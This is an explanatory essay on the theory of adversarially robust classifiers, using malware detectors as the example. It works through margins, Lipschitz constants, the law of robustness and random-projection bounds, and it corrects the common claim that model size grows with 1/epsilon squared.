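# How large must a robust classifier be? The 1/epsilon-squared bound and what it means for malware detectors

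## Attack budgets, margins and model size: the terms explained

Several theorems in machine-learning theory support some version of the claim that a classifier needs many more parameters if it has to withstand small hostile changes to its input. If the claim holds for malware detectors, which sort files into malicious and benign, then a detector below a certain size will let altered malware through however well it is trained. Whether it holds depends on what "small", "withstand" and "size" mean.

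A classifier is a function that gives each input a label, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved the best-known theorem about how large a robust classifier must be, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Classically, about n parameters are enough to fit n training examples. Under the theorem's conditions, fitting them with a function whose output changes gently as the input changes takes about n times d parameters, where d is the number of features that describe each input. People often shorten results like this to "model size grows with 1/epsilon squared", but whether that is true depends on what epsilon measures.

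### What the detector reads and what the attacker changes

A static detector judges a file without running it, and its input is either a vector of features or the raw bytes. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, a survey, describe a standard example of each. Drebin, a detector for Android apps, turns each app into a long list of zeros and ones, with a one wherever the app has a given feature: permission to send text messages, say, or a call to the function that fetches the device's ID. A linear rule then adds up the weights of the features present. MalConv, a detector for Windows programs, takes the bytes themselves, up to about two million of them, maps each byte value to a vector of learned numbers and feeds the result through a neural network. Both end in a score, and a file counts as malicious when its score passes a threshold. Some detectors are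 monotone classifiers, meaning that adding features to a file can never lower its malice score. (Attackers usually find it easier to add material to working malware than to remove any.)

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as a sample that is similar to the original, "according to certain distance metrics", but shifts the model's prediction to the attacker's choice. It lists malware classifiers among the targets of proposed attacks. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires that the altered input lie within a stated distance of the original and keep its true class, and that the classifier label the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. For malware, keeping the true class means that the file must still do its damage. Experimenters report the evasion rate,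 which is the share of altered malicious files that the detector lets through.

The perturbation budget, r, is the size of the largest change the attacker may make. It is defined only once we choose a way of measuring that size, called a norm. Suppose an attacker lowers one feature by 0.3 and another by 0.4, and leaves the rest alone. The largest change to any single feature is 0.4, the Euclidean (straight-line) length of the change is 0.5, and the number of features changed is 2.

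The choice of norm can reverse a comparison. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) measured the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label in two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). By Euclidean length, 95 per cent of the digits are at least 4.06 away and 95 per cent of the photographs at least 4.58, so the photographs look slightly easier to keep apart. By largest single change, the figures are 0.980 and 0.392, so the digits look much easier. The problem is worse in malware research, where budgets often count things that have no natural length. *Case Study* (2024), which tests malware classifiers on numerical features and on images made from files, limits the largest single change to the features. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024)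 instead allows 1,000 or 2,000 changed entries in a report that describes a program. The average report in its dataset has about 1,000 entries, so a "small perturbation" there can mean a change to every entry. Converting one of these budgets into the other requires knowing the data.

### A detector with two features

Suppose a toy detector has two numerical features, a and b, and the score 3a + 4b − 10. A file is malicious if its score is above zero and benign otherwise. A malicious file at a = 1, b = 2 scores 1, and a benign file at a = 1, b = 1 scores −3.

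The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. For a linear rule, it equals the absolute value of the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector, here √(3² + 4²) = 5. The malicious file therefore has a margin of 0.2 and the benign one a margin of 0.6. The attacker's shortest route takes the malicious file to a = 0.88, b = 1.84, where the score is zero. The margin depends on the norm. Lowering both features by 1/7 also brings the score to zero, so the malicious file's margin measured by the largest single change is about 0.14. Measured by the number of features changed, it is 1, since lowering b alone by 0.25 is enough.

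Separation, s, is half the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, so it depends on the data and not on the classifier. The two files are a distance of 1 apart, so s = 0.5. Dividing the budget by the separation gives the robustness ratio, rho = r/s. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) explains why this ratio is the quantity that matters for a fixed dataset. Multiplying every coordinate by ten also multiplies the budget and the separation by ten, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The old network still works once its first-layer weights are divided by ten, and it needs no extra parameters. The ratio has to stay below 1. Above 1, the attacker could move the malicious file and the benign file to the same point, and the classifier would have to give that point both labels.

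If the attacker has a budget of r = 0.3, then rho = 0.6. The data still allow a robust classifier, but the toy detector fails because its margin at the malicious file is only 0.2. A different rule, with the score 2b − 3, has no more parameters but succeeds because its decision boundary is better placed, with a margin of 0.5 at both files.

The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. One can think of it as the steepest slope anywhere. For the first rule L is 5, and for the second it is 2. A bound on the slope gives a bound on the margin, by an argument that *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) sets out in a few lines. Suppose a file scores at least 1. A change of length t can lower the score by at most L times t, so the altered file scores at least 1 − Lt, and that is above zero as long as t is less than 1/L. Every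 point with the other label is therefore at least 1/L away. The same argument works upside down for a benign file that scores −1 or less. (With more than two classes, the gap between the winning score and the runner-up takes the place of the score.)

The converse is false, because a classifier can have wide margins and a huge L. An example is a third rule whose score is −1 up to b = 1.49 and +1 from b = 1.51, with a straight ramp in between.

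| Score rule | Score of the malicious file | L | Guaranteed margin, 1/L | Actual margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3a + 4b − 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2b − 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ramp between b = 1.49 and b = 1.51 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The ramp is as robust as the second rule on these two files, although its L is fifty times larger. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler reason to distrust L, which is that multiplying any score by a thousand makes L a thousand times larger without changing any label. It also shows that, under mild conditions, the signed distance to the decision boundary gives the same labels as the original score and never has a slope above 1. However, there is no guarantee that a network of the same size can compute that distance. A theorem that small networks must have a large L does not, on its own, show that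 they must have small margins. This matters because Bubeck and Sellke measure robustness by L.

The guarantee of 1/L is the simplest case of certified robustness, which is a proof that no change to a given input within a stated limit alters its label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that being robust and being certifiable are logically independent. Anyone can certify a linear classifier with the formula above, but the certificates are tiny if the margins are tiny. A network that has gone through adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to fool it, may be hard to fool and still offer no proof, because training only approximately searches for the worst alteration. A certificate also does not guarantee that the label is correct. If a detector labels a piece of malware benign with great confidence, the certificate guarantees that every variant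 within the stated limit is labelled benign too.

### Counting size, and two kinds of bound

In theory, a robust classifier always exists when differently labelled points lie apart. Huster and colleagues construct one by placing a cone of height 1 over each malicious training point and a cone of depth 1 under each benign one, with each cone as wide as the separation allows. The resulting score has L equal to 1/s and correctly labels every input within s of a training point. They add that this function would probably generalise poorly to new inputs. It also has to store the whole training set, so its size grows with the number of training points.

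The size of a neural network is usually measured by its number of parameters, p. Kim and colleagues count every weight and every added constant, including zeros, though some earlier work counts only the nonzero ones. A network that takes 1,000 features as input, passes them through one hidden layer of 100 units and outputs one score has 1,001 × 100 + 101 = 100,201 parameters. Its width, the number of units in its widest hidden layer, is 100. Theorems about the width of the first hidden layer are easy to restate in terms of parameters, because each unit in that layer has one weight per feature. A tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, has no layers, so its size is the number of leaves, the endpoints where the trees store their outputs. Its score jumps from leaf to leaf, so it has no finite L. von Berg and colleagues use a more abstract measure, the logarithm of the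 number of different classifiers in a family. For networks with p parameters whose weights are rounded to a fixed grid, this is roughly p, but the measure also applies to classifiers without weights.

A lower bound on size proves that no smaller model can do a given job, and an upper bound proves that some model of the stated size can. Bubeck and Sellke prove both for gentle fitting when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Their lower bound is of order nd. Their upper bound comes from a function that places a smooth bump at each of the n training points. This function has n(d + 1) parameters, because each point needs d coordinates and one label. With 1,000 examples and 100 features that is 101,000 parameters, about a hundred times the classical count. Models with many more parameters than training examples are called overparameterised, and by the theorem, a smooth fit requires that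 excess.

Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound covers only models that fit their training data better than the noise level, which is the part of the label variation that the input cannot predict. If two files have identical features and only one is malicious, no rule based on those features can label both correctly, so a detector trained on many such pairs must make some errors. The fit gain, tau, is how far a model's training error is below the noise level, and a model with a positive tau has partly learned the noise. The theorem also assumes isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function of the data stays close to its average almost everywhere. Kim and colleagues study a different task, robust memorisation, which means correctly labelling every training point and every input within the attack budget of one. This task requires no label noise and no assumption about where the data come from.

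Neither kind of bound predicts what training will produce. A model above the lower bound may still be fragile, as the first toy rule shows, and an upper bound proves only that suitable parameter values exist, not that a training method will find them. Where the two bounds are far apart, as they still are for robust memorisation at larger values of rho, nobody knows how large a model must be. Lower bounds also differ in the data they cover. Bubeck and Sellke's holds with high probability for random samples from any distribution that meets their conditions. Kim and colleagues prove their bound on width by constructing one dataset that no narrower network can robustly memorise, and a real malware collection may be easier to memorise robustly.

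## What epsilon measures, and which way model size moves

Suppose a classifier with 10,000 parameters reaches some target accuracy under attack at a budget of r = 0.2. A file counts as correct only if the classifier labels it and every altered version within the budget correctly. The same classifier also reaches the target at r = 0.1, because every change of length 0.1 or less is also within the 0.2 budget. The smallest model that reaches the target at 0.1 therefore has at most 10,000 parameters. In general, for fixed data and a fixed target, the minimum size stays the same or falls as the budget shrinks.

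The argument also applies beyond neural networks. Size can mean the number of leaves in a tree ensemble, and the budget can count added features, since an attacker who may add ten features can do everything that an attacker limited to five can. The data can be a finite training set or a distribution that new files come from.

A classifier that is robust at budget r is also robust at every smaller budget, so 1/r² cannot be a lower bound on the number of parameters. Suppose every classifier robust at budget r needed at least c/r² parameters, for some constant c and however small r was. A classifier robust at 0.2 is also robust at 0.1, so it would need at least 100c parameters. It is also robust at 0.01, so it would need at least 10,000c, and so on without limit. No finite model could then be robust at any budget. An upper bound of c/r² could be true, but it would be loose. If 25c parameters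 are enough at r = 0.2, they are enough at every smaller budget, yet the bound keeps rising as r shrinks.

Size can rise as the budget shrinks if the target score rises too. Suppose ten files have a single feature, at positions 0 to 9, and are alternately benign and malicious, so that s = 0.5. At r = 0.4 a classifier can get all ten files robustly right, but it needs nine thresholds, one for each change of label. At r = 0.6 the budget exceeds the separation, so no classifier can get two neighbours both robustly right. The best attainable score is then five out of ten, which a rule that calls every file benign achieves with no thresholds. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a constant answer is perfectly robust on one of the two classes.

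A designer who always wants the best attainable accuracy therefore needs a larger model at a budget of 0.4 than at 0.6. The larger model classifies ten files correctly instead of five. If five were enough, the constant rule would suffice at both budgets. There is no reason to expect model size to grow as an inverse square, because the growth depends on how many differently labelled files become separable at each budget, which varies between datasets.

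### Where an inverse square is correct

Some published results do contain an inverse square of epsilon, but their epsilon is not the attacker's budget. Two are the bounds of Bubeck and Sellke and of Kim and colleagues. A third, for linear rules, appears in Blum's survey *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection* (2006). Deshpande and Karmalkar prove a fourth, for classifiers whose features are all yes-or-no, in *On Robust Concepts and Small Neural Nets* (2017). The table omits constants.

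| What epsilon stands for | Formula | What the formula counts | Kind of bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tolerated slope, L | nd/L² | Parameters of a model that fits noisy labels (Bubeck and Sellke) | Necessary |
| The separation, s, at a fixed budget r | (r/s)² × min(n − 1, d) | Units in the first hidden layer (Kim and colleagues) | Necessary for a worst-case dataset |
| The margin, g, of a linear rule | log n / g² | Dimensions left after random projection (Blum) | Sufficient |
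| The rate, q, of random noise | (1/q²) × log(1/q) × log(1/δ) | Features that determine the label on all but a share δ of inputs (Deshpande and Karmalkar) | Sufficient |

The slope formula is the easiest to misread. A small L is a strict demand and a small r is a lenient one, so the two move in opposite directions. Since a slope of L guarantees a margin of 1/L, guaranteeing a budget of r takes an L of 1/r or less. Putting L = 1/r into nd/L² gives nd × r². With 1,000 examples and 100 features, that is 25,000 parameters at r = 0.5 and 6,250 at r = 0.25, so halving the budget divides the size by four. At r = 0.1 the formula gives 1,000, which is what plain fitting needs anyway. Below that point, which in general is r = 1/√d, the formula asks for nothing extra. (The substitution does not cover rules like the ramp in the toy example, which are robust without any guarantee from their slope.)

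Bubeck and Sellke use the letter epsilon for the fit gain, which is tau here. Under their bound, including the factors that the table omits, p is at least of order (tau²/σ²) × nd/L², where σ² is the noise level. Their epsilon is in the numerator, so doubling it quadruples the minimum size.

In Kim and colleagues' bound, epsilon is the separation and mu is the budget, so the ratio (r/s)² appears as mu² over epsilon². This is the closest published match to the popular phrase. With 1,000 features, more than 1,000 examples and a budget of 0.1, the bound is about 63 units at a separation of 0.4 and 250 units at 0.2. Halving the separation quadruples the width, as the phrase implies, but it also moves benign and malicious files closer together, so the data are no longer fixed and the opening argument does not apply. On fixed data, halving the budget divides the required width by four.

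### Linear rules and random projection

The inverse square for linear rules is older than either of these bounds and can be derived almost entirely by hand. Each of n files is a vector of d features scaled to length 1, and a linear rule has a weight vector w, also of length 1. The score of a file x is w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries, and a positive score means malicious. Blum says that the rule separates the files with margin g if every score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least g. With unit lengths, the absolute value of a file's score is also its distance to the decision boundary, so the rule withstands any Euclidean budget below g.

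Random projection replaces the d features with k new ones. It uses a table with d rows and k columns, where a coin flip sets each entry to +1 or −1. To compute a file's first new feature, we multiply each old feature by the sign in its row of the first column, add the products and divide the sum by √k. Repeating this for the other columns gives a short version of the file, and doing the same to w gives a short version of the rule.

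The short rule still works because its score for a file is the average of k estimates of the original score, one from each column. Each estimate is right on average but off by about 1, which is too much to tell +0.1 from −0.1. Averaging k of them cuts the error to about 1/√k. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) gives the same result as a mean squared error of order 1/k. To keep the error below g/2, k has to be of order 1/g², which is where the inverse square comes from. The logarithm comes from needing the error to stay below g/2 for all n files at once. The chance that a given file has a large error falls exponentially as k grows, so k has to grow only with log n. Blum concludes that about log n / g² dimensions are enough to keep the files separable with margin g/2.

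For a million files, the natural logarithm of n is 13.8. The formula gives about 1,380 dimensions at g = 0.1 and about 5,530 at g = 0.05, so halving the margin quadruples the dimension.

The omitted constant is large. Blum quotes an explicit version of the underlying result, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, in which the squared distance between two given points changes by more than a fraction γ with probability at most 2 × exp(−(γ² − γ³)k/4). The score w·x is a quarter of the difference between the squared lengths of w + x and w − x, so it is enough to preserve those squared lengths to within a fraction g/2. For a 99 per cent chance of doing so for all million files, the bound gives k of about 33,400 at g = 0.1 and about 130,000 at g = 0.05. Halving g still roughly quadruples k, but even at g = 0.1 the projection reduces the number of features only if the files have more than about 33,400.

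A linear rule can rarely separate all the files in a real dataset. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (2012) points out that the guarantee still holds for any linearly separable subset of the data, so a few misclassified files do not invalidate it for the rest.

This shows that k dimensions are sufficient, but they are not necessary. The toy detector has two features, so two weights and a constant are enough however close to its boundary the files lie. A linear rule on the original d features withstands every budget below g with d weights, whatever g is. The size of the short rule also depends on whether the table of coin flips is counted. The rule has k trained weights, but the table has d × k entries. Leaving them out is reasonable because a program can regenerate them from a short random seed, but Kim and colleagues count every weight in a network and would include them.

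### What the attacker can do to the compressed rule

The margin of g/2 holds in the compressed space, but the attacker edits the original features. The projection then maps those edits to the k new features.

To see how much protection is left, we can write the compressed score as a weighted sum of the original features. The weights come from projecting w down to k dimensions and back up, which gives w plus noise. The noise adds a random weight of about 1/√k to every feature, including those that w ignores. The squares of these d random weights add up to about d/k, so the whole weight vector has a length of about √(1 + d/k) instead of 1. Margins are scores divided by this length, so every margin shrinks by that factor.

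With a million features and k = 33,400, the factor is about 5.6. A file with an original margin of 0.1 keeps a score of roughly 0.1, but its distance to the boundary in the original space is now about 0.018, and the guarantee covers only half of that. The compressed rule still labels all the unaltered files correctly, but an attacker with a fifth of the former budget can defeat it. Keeping most of the margin this way requires k to be comparable to d, which leaves no compression. The same factor appears in Bubeck and Sellke's upper bound. They project the inputs onto p/n dimensions before placing a bump at each training point, which saves parameters but multiplies L by the square root of d/(p/n). By varying the number of dimensions, they cover nearly the whole trade-off between size and slope.

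The loss is much worse if the budget r limits the largest change to any single feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that the attacker can then shift the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights, so a rule that relies on many weak features is the most exposed. Suppose the original w puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 features and zero on the rest. Its absolute weights add up to 10, so a file that scores 0.1 withstands a change of up to 0.01 in every feature. After compression, the absolute values of the million small random weights add up to roughly 4,400, and a change of about 0.00002 in every feature is enough to flip the classification.

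If the attacker chooses an edit before the coin flips, the edited file is one more point with an original margin of at least g − r, and the projection will very probably preserve the sign of its score. The damage comes from edits the attacker chooses after learning the table, or after learning enough about the scores to estimate the combined weights.

Blum also describes a construction that keeps its margin in the original space. It draws 8/a × (1/g² + ln(1/b)) example files. With probability at least 1 − b, some weighted sum of those files is a weight vector that gives at least a fraction 1 − a of files a margin of at least g/2. With a and b both at 0.01, this takes about 83,700 examples at g = 0.1 and about 323,700 at g = 0.05. An attacker who edits the original features has to overcome a margin of g/2 on at least 99 per cent of files, so here the inverse square does accompany real robustness.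 However, it counts only the coefficients in the sum. Each stored example contains d numbers, and adding the examples up gives an ordinary linear rule with d weights, whatever the value of g.

### Inverse squares that count training examples

Another 1/g² bound in the same literature limits the number of mistakes a learning algorithm makes, not the size of the model. The perceptron goes through the examples one at a time and corrects its weights whenever it makes a mistake. Blum recounts a classical theorem that it makes at most 1/g² mistakes on data with margin g, however long the sequence. The limit is 100 mistakes at g = 0.1 and 400 at g = 0.05, so 10,000 and 40,000 training examples respectively are enough for an expected error of 1 per cent. The perceptron has d weights in both cases.

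Arriaga and Vempala (2006), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning*, summarize results of this kind as "more robust concepts are easier to learn". Here "robust" describes the problem. A concept is robust if its positive and negative examples lie far apart. This is compatible with the claim that robustness against an attacker takes more resources, because a wide gap makes learning easier and an attacker who can change examples a lot reduces that gap.

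When the number of training examples needed depends on the attacker's budget, it grows with the budget, whereas the 1/epsilon-squared bound shrinks as epsilon grows. Schmidt and colleagues study two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, whose centres lie √d from the origin in opposite directions, where d is the number of features. They choose the spread so that one training example is enough to classify new, unaltered points with an error of at most 1 per cent. Then they let the attacker change every feature by up to r. For budgets up to a quarter of d^(−1/4), one example is still enough. Above that, and up to r = 1/4, about r² × √d examples are enough. No learning algorithm can manage with fewer than about r² × √d / log d in that range, whatever kind of model it trains, so doubling the budget roughly quadruples the data needed.

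*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, for every set of changes allowed to the attacker, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case over all data distributions. This does not contradict Schmidt and colleagues' result for the clouds. Ordinary learning already needs many examples on the worst-case distribution, whereas they chose a distribution on which it needs very few, so robust learning can need many times more. Neither result limits the number of parameters.

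### The popular wording

No published theorem appears to state that model size grows with 1/epsilon² when epsilon is the attacker's budget and nothing else changes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a popular essay on adversarial examples, makes the related but sounder claim that correctly labelling a whole ball of radius epsilon around each image generally takes a larger model than labelling the images alone. That claim compares a positive budget with a budget of zero, and it is consistent with the opening argument.

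The paper by Deshpande and Karmalkar is a plausible source of the phrase because it combines robustness, network size and 1/epsilon². It considers classifiers with d yes-or-no features. Noise flips each feature independently with probability q (epsilon, in the paper), and a classifier's noise sensitivity is the share of inputs whose label changes as a result. Deshpande and Karmalkar prove that if a linear rule has low enough noise sensitivity, about 1/q² features, up to logarithmic factors, determine its label on nearly all inputs. A network with one hidden layer can then approximate the rule, and its size does not depend on d.

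The theorem is therefore about how small a network can be, which is the reverse of the popular claim. Given a rule that is already stable, it guarantees that a small network can approximate that rule. The opening argument does not apply here, because the theorem does not start from a dataset and derive what robustness requires. A rule that is stable under heavier noise needs fewer features, which fits the paper's remark that more stable concepts have smaller networks.

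Stability under random noise is also a much weaker property than robustness to an attacker. A detector might use a single permission as its only feature. If noise flips each feature with probability 0.01, the verdict changes on only 1 per cent of inputs, so the detector is very stable in Deshpande and Karmalkar's sense. But an attacker who can change that permission evades it every time.

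## The proof that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also involves random noise, but in the labels rather than the features. It concerns n training examples drawn independently from one distribution. Each example has d features, written together as x, and a label y between −1 and +1. For a detector, +1 can stand for malicious and −1 for benign. A model with p adjustable parameters gives each example a score f(x), and its training error is the average of (f(x) − y)² over the training set.

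The best guess at y from the features alone is g(x), the average label of all files with those features. The remainder, z = y − g(x), is noise, and the noise level σ² is the average of z². If a fair coin decides every label, g(x) is zero everywhere and σ² is 1. If the features determine the correct label but a random 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, σ² is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.04. A model's fit gain, tau, is the amount by which its training error falls below σ².

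The theorem says that, with high probability over the draw of the examples, every model in the class with a fit gain of at least tau has

L ≥ C × (tau/σ) × √(nd/p),

where C stands for constant and logarithmic factors. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p ≥ C² × (tau²/σ²) × nd/L².

The words "every model in the class" mean that it makes no difference how training finds the model. For an exact fit, tau equals σ², so the factor tau²/σ² is simply σ². It is 1 for coin-flip labels and 0.04 when 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, which makes the minimum size 25 times smaller. The 2021 conference version of Bubeck and Sellke had tau² in place of tau²/σ², which would make it 25 times smaller again. (The improvement requires d to be at least a constant times L²σ²/tau².)

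### The two-layer conjecture

The theorem grew out of a conjecture about two-layer neural networks, the simplest kind. In these networks, each of k neurons computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a fixed function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then outputs a weighted sum of the results. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that for random points on a sphere with coin-flip labels, every such network that fits the data exactly has an L of at least order √(n/k). Since k neurons have about kd parameters, this is the same order as √(nd/p).

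About n/d neurons, one for every d examples, are enough to memorise the labels. If the conjecture is right, a network that small has an L of at least order √d, and bringing L down to a constant takes at least about n neurons, one per example. A smooth network of that size is easy to build. Neuron i computes 10 × ReLU(x_i·x − 0.9), which is 1 at training point x_i and zero at all the others, because random points in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Multiplying each neuron's output by its point's label and adding the results gives an exact fit with a slope of at most 10.

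Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved some special cases, including the case where n is about as large as d. They also trained networks on 10,000 random examples with between 10 and 5,000 features, and measured the slope at 1,000 random points. As d grew, the steepest slope they found stayed roughly constant in networks with n neurons but grew in proportion to √d in networks with 10n/d neurons, as they had predicted. These measurements may understate the maximum slope, because random sampling can miss the steepest point.

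*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved the conjecture for two-layer networks with weights of limited size. Bubeck and Sellke extended the law to almost any model with p parameters, but they also had to limit the weights. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved the two-layer conjecture without that limit, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and every other fixed piecewise-linear activation function.

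### One smooth function and one random label

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips and the fit is exact. Bubeck and Sellke start from a single function f, chosen before anyone sees the data, and ask how likely it is to fit the data by luck. Earlier work tried instead to measure the size of the whole set of two-layer networks.

Isoperimetry answers this for one example. A distribution satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with slope at most L, the chance that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most

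2 × exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

If each feature independently follows a bell curve with variance 1/d, then c is 1 and a typical input has length close to 1. Taking f to be L times a single feature shows where the formula comes from, because f then has standard deviation L/√d. Spreading the weight equally over 100 features gives the same standard deviation, since each weight has to be L/10 to keep the slope at L. Under isoperimetry, more complicated functions with the same slope cannot vary much more than this.

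To fit the labels, f has to equal +1 at every malicious file and −1 at every benign one. Those values are 2 apart, so the average of f is at least 1 away from one of them, which we call the hard label. If the average is 0.3, for instance, the hard label is −1, and f has to drop by 1.3 to reach it. The chance that f equals the hard label at a random file is at most 2 × exp(−d/(2cL²)). With d = 100 and c = 1, this bound is 0.27 at L = 5 and 0.0000075 at L = 2. At L = 10 it is 1.2, which rules out nothing, because a function that steep can easily take both values.

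### From one label to a whole class of models

About half of the n coin flips come up with the hard label, whichever label that is. The examples are independent, so their probabilities multiply. With n = 100,000 and L = 2, the chance that f fits all 50,000 hard examples is at most 0.0000075 to the power of 50,000, or about 1 in 10^256,000. Leaving out constants, Bubeck and Sellke write this chance as exp(−nd/L²).

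Training does not choose f in advance, of course. It searches a whole class of functions for one that fits. Suppose that the class contains N functions, all with slope at most L. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. The chance that any of the N functions fits is therefore at most

N × exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²).

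This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L², so a class can contain a smooth function that fits random labels only if it contains an enormous number of functions.

A model whose parameters can be any real numbers has infinitely many settings, which would make the union bound useless. Bubeck and Sellke therefore use a finite grid of settings with slope at most L, fine enough that every setting with slope at most L has a neighbour on the grid whose scores differ from its own by at most tau/8 on every possible input. Scores and labels lie between −1 and +1, so moving to the neighbour changes the training error by at most 4 × tau/8 = tau/2. If a model has a fit gain of tau, its neighbour has a fit gain of at least tau/2, so it is enough to show that no setting on the grid has a fit gain that large.

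The number of grid points, N, depends on the number of parameters, p. If each parameter needs 1,000 possible values, the grid has 1,000^p points, and log N is about 6.9p. In general, log N is p times a logarithm that depends on the range of the parameters and how sensitive the scores are to them. Since log N must be at least nd/L², p must be at least nd/L² divided by that logarithm.

We could skip the grid for a model on a real computer, because a program that stores each of its p parameters in 32 bits can represent at most 2^(32p) different models. This means log N is at most 22.2p.

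### Where the square comes from

The square in nd/L² comes from the square in the exponent of the bell curve. The scores of a function with slope L have a standard deviation of about L/√d, so a score 1 away from the average is m = √d/L standard deviations away. The chance of a score that far out falls like exp(−m²/2). Halving L doubles m, which quadruples the exponent and so the number of parameters.

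The power of L in the bound depends on how fast the chance of an extreme score falls. Some distributions satisfy only a weaker condition, the Poincaré inequality, under which that chance may fall like exp(−m) instead of exp(−m²/2). Bubeck and Sellke say that their argument would then give L ≥ n√d/p, up to constants, or p ≥ n√d/L. For a slope well below √d, halving L only doubles the size this version requires. With 100,000 examples, 100 features and L = 1, it requires a million parameters, while the main theorem requires ten million.

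Counting standard deviations also explains the factor tau²/σ², which appears once the fit no longer has to be exact. The label is g(x) + z, so the training error is the average of (z + g(x) − f(x))². Expanding the square gives three terms:

- the average of z², which is close to σ²
- twice the average of z × (g(x) − f(x))
- the average of (g(x) − f(x))², which cannot be negative

The average of z × g(x) is close to zero because the noise z can't be predicted from the features. The training error can therefore fall to σ² − tau only if the average of z × f(x) is at least about tau/2, which means the scores f(x) must correlate with the noise.

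A function chosen in advance can have such a correlation only by chance. The noise has a standard deviation of σ and the score has a standard deviation of about L/√d, so their product has a standard deviation of about σL/√d. Averaging over n examples reduces this to σL/√(nd). A correlation of order tau is then about tau × √(nd)/(σL) standard deviations from zero. For the class to contain a function that correlates this strongly by chance, log N must be at least about the square of that number, (tau²/σ²) × nd/L², which is the theorem up to a logarithmic factor.

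### An example with 100,000 files

Suppose a model exactly fits a training set of n = 100,000 files, each with d = 100 features and a coin-flip label, and that c = 1. Then nd is 10 million. The second column of the table gives the usual formula, without constants or logarithms. The last column keeps the constants of the exact-fit argument by dividing (n/2) × (d/(2L²) − log 2) by 22.2, the most that a 32-bit parameter can add to log N.

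| L | nd/L² | Parameters per file, by that formula | Minimum with constants, for 32-bit parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 | None |
| 5 | 400,000 | 4 | About 2,900 |
| 2 | 2,500,000 | 25 | About 26,600 |
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 100 | About 111,000 |

The gap between the two minimum sizes is about a hundredfold or more. It is wider for the general theorem, which also covers approximate fits. Bubeck and Sellke's simplest version has an exponent of tau² × nd/(10,000 × cL²), so at L = 1 it requires log N of only about 1,000, which 46 parameters of 32 bits can provide. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, tracks every constant without trying to make any of them small, and divides nd by about 262,000 where Bubeck and Sellke divide it by 10,000. The theorem is good evidence for how the minimum size scales with n, d and L, but it can't establish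 that a particular detector with a million parameters is too small.

### A model that reaches the bound

Although the constants are loose, the minimum number of parameters is still of order nd. Bubeck and Sellke show this with a function that has a bump at each training point. Random points on a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions are very likely to be at least 1 apart, as long as n grows no faster than a power of d. Each bump can therefore fall to zero before it reaches any other training point, so the sum of the bumps fits every label with a slope that does not depend on n.

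Storing this function takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 10.1 million in the example. By a standard estimate, the closest two of 100,000 random points in 100 dimensions are about 0.93 apart, so cones with a radius of 0.46 do not overlap. Their slope is about 2.2.

Smaller models can use the same construction after projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions. Projection brings the points closer together, so the bumps have to be steeper by a factor of √(nd/p), which is the slope in the lower bound. For example, projecting from 100 dimensions to 25 requires about a quarter of the parameters, but it halves the typical distance between two points and so doubles the slope.

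The projection works only when p/n is at least of order log n, which is 11.5 here. With fewer dimensions, some points land almost on top of each other. There is therefore no reason to expect the construction to cover the first two rows of the table, where it would have to separate 100,000 points in one dimension or in four.

The construction also shows the effect of the factor σ². If only 1 per cent of the labels are wrong and a simple smooth rule gives the right label everywhere else, the model needs bumps only at the 1,000 mislabelled files, to override the rule there. Storing these bumps takes 1,000 × 101 = 101,000 numbers. The formula σ² × nd/L² gives about 400,000 at L = 1, which is the same order of magnitude.

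### Why the bound stops growing

On paper nd/L² goes to infinity as L goes to zero, but a model with n(d + 1) parameters is already about as smooth as an exact fit can be. Two points on a sphere of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, and a typical pair is 1.41 apart. A score that has to climb from −1 to +1 over a distance of 1.41 has a slope of at least 1.4, however many parameters the model has. (No exact fit can therefore reach the last row of the table, which only marks the scale.)

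A function with a smaller slope can partly fit the labels. Cones with a slope of 0.1 and a radius of 0.46 reach a height of 0.046. The training error is then about 0.91, so the fit gain is 0.09, and (tau²/σ²) × nd/L² is about 8 million. If we flatten the cones further, tau shrinks in proportion to L, so tau/L levels off and the bound stays of order nd.

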